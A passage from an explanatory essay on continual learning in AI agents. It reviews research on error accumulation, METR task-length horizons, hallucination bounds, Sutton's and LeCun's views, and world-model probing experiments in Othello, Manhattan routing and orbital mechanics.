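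Real models' accuracy did not stay constant. When they had to answer without reasoning first, all but the two smallest had almost perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet even the best of this group, the open model Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within fifteen turns. A constant accuracy of 99% would have left 86% of runs free of errors at that point.

To test whether the growing context lowered accuracy, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. They replaced the model's past answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the past answers were correct, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights showed almost no effect of length but still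 showed self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

In this case, each mistake makes the next more likely, which violates LeCun's assumption that errors are independent and makes the models less reliable than that assumption implies. A person doing the same sums would usually improve with practice.

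Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer, did better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model more towards getting the right result and less towards matching what came before. The software also removes the working from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh, and the team found that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, but asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

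That second explanation raises a problem for anyone who hopes to build a continual learner this way, because a model that ignores its earlier answers can't learn from its mistakes, even though those mistakes don't affect its later answers.

The team then asked how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, could not do more than six. Its reasoning counterpart R1 did over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5, the best model they tested, 2,176. If GPT-5 made uncorrected errors at a constant rate, it would make about one in 10,000 steps. The models that reasoned in writing also produced many more tokens. If each token carried a new risk of an unrecoverable error, the extra tokens would have made these models less accurate.

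Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as a feature of current models that different training might remove, rather than a property of the architecture. They also found it in more realistic tests of agents, but their main task is artificial, with one correct plan and no doubt about whether a step succeeded.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time.

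*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier.

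By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

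METR's trend in time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

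Longer horizons are consistent with (1 − e)ⁿ, because a falling e would also produce them. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, suspects that this is mostly what happened. On his account, developers used scale, better data and post-training to lower the error rate until the usable length, roughly 1/e tokens, exceeded what users needed. Suppose a 12-hour task takes an agent 200,000 tokens. To succeed on half its attempts without ever recovering from an error, the agent would need an error rate of about 3.5 per million tokens. An agent that made mistakes far more often but repaired nearly all of them could succeed just as often, so success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

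The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that agents run a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. A constant risk would make the 50% horizon about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). For GPT-5 the ratio is about 5.5, so its success rate falls more gradually with task length than a constant risk predicts. Fithian (2026) also found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rises steadily with length below and above that range.

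METR runs an agent six times on each task, and these repeated attempts are even more revealing. If every attempt at a task near the horizon were an independent coin toss, all six would succeed on about one task in 64. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures therefore depended much more on which task it had than on random slips. This matters for continual learning because checking can catch random slips, but an agent that fails the same task all six times is missing something it would have to learn.

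METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents perform less well in figures from inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), using data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents finish without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They do well at checking on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that serves models to users.

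Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that METR's trend implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times the figure for work inside OpenAI. That figure would be about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from other benchmark scores, beyond the range METR considers reliable, and the internal tasks may include some that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, the gap between succeeding 50% of the time and 80% of the time is large.

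A client would usually want a success rate above 80%. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, but it expects them to grow at a similar pace. If the risk of failure stayed constant over time, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about ten minutes at 99%. GPT-5's more gradual curve suggests the true figure could be shorter. Fast progress on long tasks has weakened LeCun's explanation for the sceptics' doubts about reliability more than it has weakened the doubts themselves.

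### Learning from text that contains no mistakes of one's own

Part of that explanation concerns training. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the preceding text, which people wrote, so it never reads its own earlier guesses. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In use, the model has to continue its own text, mistakes included, and may reach a kind of passage it never saw in training.

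Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the cost of this mismatch for machines that imitate experts in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε whenever it is in a situation the expert would have reached, and has no idea what to do anywhere else. If it first errs at step t of a task with T steps, it may get all the remaining T − t steps wrong. Summing over every t gives an expected number of wrong steps of at most about

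ε T² / 2

An imitator that recovers at once makes only about ε T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the first kind makes about 370 wrong steps on average and the second makes one. (The bound for the first kind is 500, because the sum counts some cases twice.)

The usual remedy is to train the model on situations that its own outputs create. Sinha and colleagues credit Ranzato and co-authors with proposing reinforcement learning for this purpose in 2015, when language models were far weaker. Post-training by reinforcement learning now does something similar on a large scale, because it scores text the model wrote and so favours recovering from a bad step. Pretraining text also includes some examples of recovery, since people correct each other in forum threads, although most published papers leave out the mistakes the author made along the way.

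In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning the right next token in the first place, so that it fails even before errors can accumulate. They demonstrated this with a star-shaped graph, in which, say, five arms, each a chain of nodes, lead out from a central start node. The model reads all the connections in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from start to goal.

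Only the first move is difficult. To choose the right arm, the model has to trace the chain back from the goal. After that, each node has just one onward connection, which the model can look up. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct first node during training, so it quickly learns the lookup and predicts every later token correctly without using the goal. The loss on those later tokens then falls almost to zero, so they no longer train the model to plan. The model has to learn the whole search from the single token at the first move, which it fails to do.

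Bachmann and Nagarajan tested the trained models on new graphs of exactly the type they had trained on. When the models wrote on their own, they picked an arm more or less at random, so with five arms they would be right about a fifth of the time. This happened with both transformers, the usual design for language models, and Mamba, a different kind of network.

The simplest fix was to have the model write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the start. Every step is then an easy lookup, and the same networks solve the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct answer during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path without seeing its earlier nodes, and this worked for some graphs. The Belief State Transformer, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns to predict both the token after a beginning and the token before an ending, and it solves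 the star task. Arvid Frydenlund showed in 2025 that ordinary autoregressive models can also learn the task if the training is arranged to prevent the shortcut.

The star task shows a real failure of a common training method, but it is weak evidence for the claim about architecture. A model that writes one token at a time can solve the problem if it writes the answer in the easy order or is trained differently. A reasoning model may also be able to trace the path backwards in its working and then write it forwards.

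### False statements that come from ignorance

A model may also state something false because it never had enough information, even if it made no earlier mistakes in the text. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues analysed this kind of error, usually called hallucination, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They link writing to the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

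Let V be the set of valid statements and E a larger set of plausible errors. A model assigns probability m(x) to each statement x. To use it as a judge, accept x as valid if m(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Test this judge on a half-and-half mixture of real valid statements and errors picked at random, and let c be the share it gets wrong. Then

m(E) ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

where m(E) is the chance that the model writes an error. The proof has two parts:

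- Each error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors it accepts is therefore no larger than the probability with which the model writes them.
- The valid statements that the judge rejects make up a certain share of real text. The model gives rejected statements nearly the same total probability, and δ is the difference. Some of that probability belongs to errors. The rest belongs to valid statements with at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in all.

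Adding the two parts gives the bound. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities in a simple way. If there are also many more ways to be wrong than right, a model will write errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge them.

Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the analysis implies that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Statisticians have long used the share of facts seen once to estimate the total probability of facts not seen at all.

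This derivation does not depend on writing one token at a time. The same bound would apply to a system that produced whole paragraphs at once, if it fitted its probabilities to the same text. The bound also assumes that the fact has to come from training. A model that has the dispatcher's message in its context can read a closing time in Leeds there, even if that time is nowhere in the training data.

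A model can also escape the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame ordinary grading for discouraging this. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always pays at least as well as abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

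p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

OpenAI's post accompanying the paper compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%. A small version of GPT-5 was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on the remaining 52%. Judged by right answers alone, the older model looks slightly better, even though it was wrong almost three times as often. Abstaining helps more on an agent's long task than on a quiz, because stopping to ask can prevent an error that would spoil all the later steps, though somebody then has to answer the agent's question.

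### Proofs that cover every computer

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli reach a stronger conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that builds an object to differ from every item on a list. They list all the models of some class as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible questions as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. They then define the correct answer to question sᵢ as one that none of the first i models outputs. Model h₁ is therefore wrong about every question, h₂ is wrong about every question from the second onwards, and so on, so every model in the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

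The proof is valid, but it does not depend on the models being language models. It would also work for a list of pocket calculators, of the world-model systems LeCun wants to build, or of human brains, if a computer could in principle simulate them. It also applies to systems that keep learning. If a system updates itself after every question, the next correct answer can be defined as anything other than what the system is about to say, so it will be wrong every time, however much it learns. Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in the 1960s against the idea of a universal rule for learning from experience. Because the limit applies equally to frozen models and to perfect continual learners, it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

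The proof also chooses the correct answers after seeing the models, specifically to make the models wrong, and real questions don't arise that way. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that although infinitely many such questions exist, good enough training data can make the probability of meeting them negligible. Xu and colleagues also count any departure from the defined answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues count only false statements, and under that definition they give a simple counterexample to inevitability: a program that uses a database of known answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

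## Whether predicting text gives a model goals and knowledge of the world

Sutton and LeCun give different reasons why an agent keeps failing the same task. Sutton thinks a language model has no goal and no way to predict what the world will do. LeCun thinks it learned from the wrong material and predicts the wrong kind of thing. Both claims are about what training on text can produce, and researchers have begun to test them on networks small enough to examine.

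### Sutton's argument from goals

Sutton gave his fullest version of this argument in Patel's 2025 interview. He argues that text records what people said in various situations, so a network that learns to continue text learns what a person would say. A world model instead predicts what will happen if one takes a given action. The people who wrote the text had world models, but Sutton holds that a network does not acquire those models by imitating the writers' sentences.

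Sutton then argues that a language model cannot learn from its conversations because it has no goal. A system can learn from ordinary interaction only if something in the interaction shows whether it acted well, as winning or losing does for a chess player. In his view, a model without a goal has no right reply to give, so nothing that happens afterwards can show that it was wrong. He concludes that pretraining does not even supply prior knowledge, since a prior belief has to be about something that later evidence can check.

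A goal may seem too distant to guide daily learning. Patel raised the case of a founder whose company might pay off once in ten years. Sutton answered with temporal-difference learning, one of the techniques that made his name. The agent learns a value function V, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and after every step it computes

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ the new one, r any reward received on the way, and γ the discount. Suppose a chess-playing agent captures a bishop and its estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. With γ close to one and no reward until the game ends, δ is about 0.1, so the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar positions. A ten-year goal can therefore produce a learning signal every day, but only in a system that has the goal.

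Patel objected that a model will give a sensible answer if you ask it what a user is likely to say next. Sutton replied that the model won't change if the user says something different from its answer, so it hasn't made a prediction in the sense he cares about. Patel then proposed next-token prediction as the goal. Sutton rejected this too, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. That is true of pretraining, where the text is already fixed, but less true of an agent whose output can change its environment, for example by deleting files.

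### Imitation as a starting point

Patel's main reply was that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess, which reinforcement learning can then improve. An untrained network that picks at random from 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. A model trained to imitate people might produce that answer 1% of the time. It would then have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and reinforcement learning could use that success to make the answer more likely in later attempts.

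He pointed to the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but he distinguished mathematics, which he treated as computation, from the empirical world, where the consequences of actions have to be learned. On the Sequoia Capital podcast in 2026, he made the broader claim that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered for itself. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since Google DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of each game it played and planned with it.

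Sutton and Javed also argue that imitation plays little part in natural learning. A child can't tell from hearing the word "Paris" how to move its tongue, and Javed notes that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks people could never have worked out how to hunt and prepare seals without copying their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. The argument about movement is a good one for robots, but it doesn't apply to text, because a model can write exactly the tokens that an expert wrote.

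Sutton's claim about goals fits a model that has only been pretrained. Post-training supplies a reward, as he accepts in the case of proofs, but this stops when the model is released. A company could keep supplying a reward after release, for example by recording whether each van reached the warehouse before it closed. Many jobs have no such clear measure, which is a serious practical difficulty, but it would affect any learner that depends on reward.

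Sutton's claim about world models is also independent of his claim about goals. He describes an agent as having four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component and a transition model, which predicts the consequences of actions. The transition model, he told Patel, learns from what happened, not from reward. On his own account, then, a system needs a record of actions and their results to learn how the world behaves, but it doesn't need a goal.

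Some text is such a record. When an agent runs a program, the tokens of the error message come from the computer and not from a person. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows how one network can handle both jobs as conditional prediction. With h for the history so far, a for an action and o for the observation that follows,

policy: p(a | h)  world model: p(o | h, a)

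A language model trained on transcripts of agents at work could learn both goals and knowledge of the world. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training on text gives it good knowledge of the world.

### LeCun's case for predicting something more abstract

LeCun's first objection is to text as training material. According to PPC Land, he estimated in his 2025 slides that a four-year-old has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, and that a large language model is trained on 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. The child's total works out to roughly two megabytes a second if it has been awake for about 16,000 hours. From what it sees, the child learns that cups fall and that a ball behind a sofa still exists, which people seldom write down.

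The comparison is weaker than it looks because bytes measure the volume of data, not how much information it contains. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of the child's data is repetition, while text carries more information per byte. Children who are blind from birth still learn how objects behave. LeCun's claim that text omits much of what people know about the physical world is therefore better supported than his implication that a system must see in order to learn it.

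He also objects to training a network to predict video frames. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are a limited number of tokens, but there are too many possible next frames to list. If a network must output a single frame and is trained to minimize squared error, it does best by averaging the possibilities, so a pedestrian who might step left or right appears as a blur of both positions. The network also uses capacity on the movement of leaves, which it could never predict accurately.

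LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns an input x, such as part of a video, into a list of numbers E(x). A predictor P takes those numbers, and an action a if there is one, and estimates the encoding of y, the part that is hidden or comes later. Training reduces

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can omit the leaves from E(y), so the predictor does not have to predict them. But E could also turn every input into the same numbers, which would make the loss zero without the network learning anything. Researchers call this failure collapse. One remedy, VICReg, adds a penalty if any of the numbers varies too little from input to input, and another if two of them carry the same information.

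Meta's V-JEPA 2 trains in two phases. It first predicts the encodings of masked parts of videos, and then learns how actions change what comes next. A system of this kind can plan by search. It encodes the present scene as z₀, applies zₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ, aₖ₊₁) to a candidate sequence of H actions, and looks for the sequence that makes

‖z_H − E(goal)‖²

as small as possible, where the goal might be a picture of the finished task. In model-predictive control, the robot carries out only the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan. This matters because the predictor reads its own output at each imagined step, so its errors can accumulate too.

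| | Language model | JEPA with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A probability for each possible next token | The encoding of a hidden or future part of the scene |
| Training penalty | Low probability on the actual token | Distance between the predicted and actual encodings |
| Loophole in training | Shortcuts that fit the text | Collapse to a constant encoding |
| Choice of action | Draws the next token | Searches for actions whose predicted result is near the goal |

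The results PPC Land lists are about vision and movement. V-JEPA's prediction error rises sharply when a video shows something physically impossible. I-JEPA, a version for still images, needed about a fifth as many training iterations as comparable methods. DINO-WM, a related world model, plans how a robot should handle objects by predicting how visual features will change. Its longer-range predictions were better than those of existing methods. LeCun also describes planning at several levels, from how to get from New York to Paris down to how to avoid obstacles. His slides list large-scale training and better planning algorithms as work still to do. He has since founded a company, AMI Labs, that focuses on world models.

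These results support LeCun's view on physical prediction, where a model trained on text should be weakest. They are not evidence about accounting or mathematics, where much of the relevant world is already text. A JEPA also comes closer than a chatbot to what Sutton wants, because the next frame always arrives and the prediction can be checked against it. But somebody has to supply the goal, and its weights stay fixed after training unless its makers add a way to update them.

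### A board inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves forms a representation of the board. If text prediction cannot produce a world model, the network should have no such representation. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Discs can change colour many times in a game, so a list of past moves does not directly show which moves are legal now.

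The team trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello games, in which each token names one of the 60 squares a player can move to. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that use the network's internal activity to predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the probes had an error rate of 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one.

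A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the team also intervened. *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains that they altered the network's activity until the probes read off a slightly different position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the altered position, so the internal board was helping to produce the output.

The original probes worked only if they were small neural networks. Nanda and Lee (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that much simpler linear probes work if they classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This makes sense because a network that predicts both players' moves can then apply the same rule on every turn. Nanda and Lee could also change the network's predictions by adding a vector to its activity.

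Yuan and Søgaard repeated the exercise with seven kinds of language model. After training on the full set of computer-generated games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. On the smaller set of real championship games, the rate was between 3% and 14%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, it rose to between 22% and 37%. Earlier training on ordinary language did not reliably help and often made the results worse.

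The Othello result challenges Sutton's claim that imitation yields no model of the world. Much of the training data came from a program playing by the rules, so in that data there was no person with a world model to copy. The network still built a representation of the board, which it had never observed, because that representation made the next token easier to predict. But Othello has only 64 squares and its rules never change, so a few million games cover it well.

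### Good routes from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether good predictions are enough to show that a network has the right model. They illustrate a reason to doubt this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

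For a more realistic case they used Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained networks to predict the next direction on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with distances altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. The networks became very good at this, and the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

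The team then tested whether the network had learned a consistent map. When two routes lead to the same corner and the destination is the same, the same directions are possible from there. A network with a consistent map should therefore accept the same continuations after both routes. In a separate test, the team forced detours by sometimes replacing the turn the network produced with a random legal one.

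| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Score for treating two routes to the same place alike | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Detours at only 1% of turns cut the shortest-path network's success rate from 99% to 69%. The map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Adding errors to correct routes at the network's error rate gave a far better map, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

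Most of these measures would have missed the problem. The probes that gave impressive results on Othello also did well here, because a network can encode its current location without consistently representing where it can go next. The same tests gave similar results on language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified three-person seating puzzle, but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

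The comparison between training sets is most relevant to Sutton's argument. All three networks were transformers trained on next-token prediction, but the one trained on random walks coped with detours and the two trained on efficient routes did not. Likewise, the Othello model trained on computer-generated games handled detours almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. Experts rarely take wrong turns, so their behaviour shows only a narrow part of the world. Sutton is right that a learner benefits from trying things, but the results suggest that the failures came from the choice of data rather than from next-token prediction itself.

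### Orbits without gravity

A year later some of the same researchers moved from streets to planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the fact that they are ellipses. It took Isaac Newton to explain them by a force that also applies to other problems:

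F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To find out which kind of knowledge the network had, the team trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet. A network that had something like Newton's law inside it should learn the force quickly and extend it correctly, but this network's predictions were poor. The team then used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different laws, including one in which the force depends on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

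The same approach explains what the Othello networks had learned. When the team trained one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it produced still implied the correct set of legal moves. The network had kept as much of the board as it needed to predict the next token, and tended to represent different positions the same way if they allowed the same moves.

The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose models from mid-2025. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, not labelled as such, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the training data of all three. This is weak evidence about current models, because the test covered only five solar systems and the models tested are now well out of date.

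*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the orbit network failed. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. Nothing in this encoding indicated that bin 3,000 lies beside bin 3,001, and even after 20 billion tokens the network had learned only roughly which bins were close together. Without accurate distances, it could not compute a force that depends on distance.

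Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, errors built up so fast that the predicted orbits sent planets into the sun or off into space, but adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from errors. It then predicted better than the version with tokens. Probes showed that it had learned a description of orbits like Kepler's, since it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.

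To get Newton, they shortened the context to two positions. Newton's law allows this because, for a short interval Δt, the next position follows from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2 r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t) / ‖r(t)‖³

where r is the planet's position measured from the sun and M is the sun's mass. With no room to fit an ellipse, the network learned to represent the force, and a linear probe could read it off almost exactly. Yet the Kepler version still made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise. Lower prediction error therefore does not always go with a deeper model, which is awkward for anyone who expects understanding to emerge from better prediction alone.

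The study refutes the idea that transformers cannot represent Newtonian forces. It is weaker evidence that they would find unknown laws, because the researchers already knew the answer and used it to choose a context of two.

### A theorem about capable agents

All these experiments start with a network and look for a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start with what an agent can do. Their agent acts in a world with finitely many states, which it can observe fully and whose rules do not change. It receives goals made of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then the office". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query the agent's choices can recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

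√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works like finding out a gambler's odds by offering bets. To estimate the probability P that a door opens when the agent pushes it, you offer the agent a choice between two goals: the door opens at most r times in n pushes, or it opens more than r times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal, and its first action shows which one it chose. You repeat this with different values of r and estimate P from the value at which the agent switches goals. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.075.

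The theorem makes no assumption about training, so it applies even to a language-model agent that learned entirely by imitation. If such an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its choices contain a predictive model of its surroundings. To reject this conclusion, Sutton would have to deny that language-model agents are this broadly competent, which he could reasonably do for many settings. In Sutton's favour, Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perform perfectly without any world model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action.

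Real agents do well at some goals and fail at others, which violates the theorem's main condition. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the world as long as their average performance was good.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, took up this unevenness, citing Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choice depends only on its goal and the current state cannot keep any fixed standard over all goals as the goals grow longer. They therefore test one transition at a time. A shopping agent might have a poor model of most of a website and still succeed if its model of the login and payment steps is accurate. For a transition that passes, the error is at most

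1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ P(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.037, about half the earlier one. However, the test compares the agent with the true probability, which a tester knows in a simulator but rarely in an office.

An agent can have access to a world model and still use it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, a January 2026 paper, gave agents a world model to consult before acting and counted how often it turned failure into success (helped) or success into failure (hurt). In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the world model helped GPT-5 in 18.8% of cases and hurt it in 4.7%. In a navigation task, it helped GPT-5 in 7.3% of cases and hurt it in 23.3%. It hurt the smaller GPT-4o-mini even in FrozenLake, in 32.8% of cases, and helped it in only 3.1%. Attaching one of LeCun's predictors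 to a language model would therefore not be enough unless the language model also learned when to rely on it.

### Whether updating could repair a poor world model

The taxi results give some reason to think that a deployed model with a poor map of its part of the world could improve if its developer let it keep learning. The network trained on random walks had the same kind of architecture and training objective as the others, so the right experience might be what a model with a poor map needs. The model would get some of that experience from its work, as roads close and customers change their minds. Sutton expects models to improve this way, and on the Sequoia Capital podcast he described continual deep learning as the step that would let an agent keep its model of the world up to date.

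The experience has to include mistakes and detours, though. If a company trained its model only on jobs that went well, that would be like adding more shortest paths to the training data. The model would get better at routine work but might remain just as fragile when something unexpected happened.

The orbit results are less encouraging because the network's poor world model interfered with learning itself. Vafa and colleagues updated the network's weights using correct examples of the force, but it learned a different law for each sample of solar systems. How a network generalizes from a few examples depends on which situations it already represents as similar, and if it groups them wrongly, each correction spreads to the wrong cases. In their Othello tests, the networks that grouped positions more accurately also tended to learn new tasks about the board better, with correlations between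 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the task.

For example, if a street in Manhattan closes, a system with a sound map needs to learn only that one fact to correct every route. A system that has learned routes without a consistent map may need a separate correction for each journey that used the street. The simplified map has about 9,800 streets but nearly 21 million pairs of origin and destination, so the second system could keep learning for years and still send drivers down the closed street on journeys that were new to it.

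Some faults also come from design choices that updates during use do not change. The orbit network's trouble began with how its designers divided space into tokens. In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues found that the network learned which tokens were neighbours better with more data, but the gains slowed markedly as the data grew. Using fewer, larger bins helped dramatically. A deployed model with such a fault could in principle learn to overcome it, but its developer would do better to change the input format and train again.

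## What a model with fixed weights can learn from its context

How much a frozen model can improve during use, without notes or other tools, depends on what it can learn from its context. The context-only claim is that this learning can never be open-ended. Researchers showed more than thirty years ago that a network can learn without changing any weight, so the claim cannot be settled by defining learning as changing weights.

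### A learning algorithm stored in weights

When a network's weights are frozen, its activations, which are the values its units take, still change with every input. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at the next step, so they can also carry information forward. Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that a recurrent network whose weights never change can approximate the learning algorithms of networks whose weights do. The theorem covers most of the networks and algorithms in use at the time.

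The trick is to store one network's weights as another network's activations. Let w be the weights of a small network, held in the activations of a large one whose own weights are θ. When the large network receives an input xₜ and the right answer yₜ, it computes

wₜ₊₁ = F(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ; θ)

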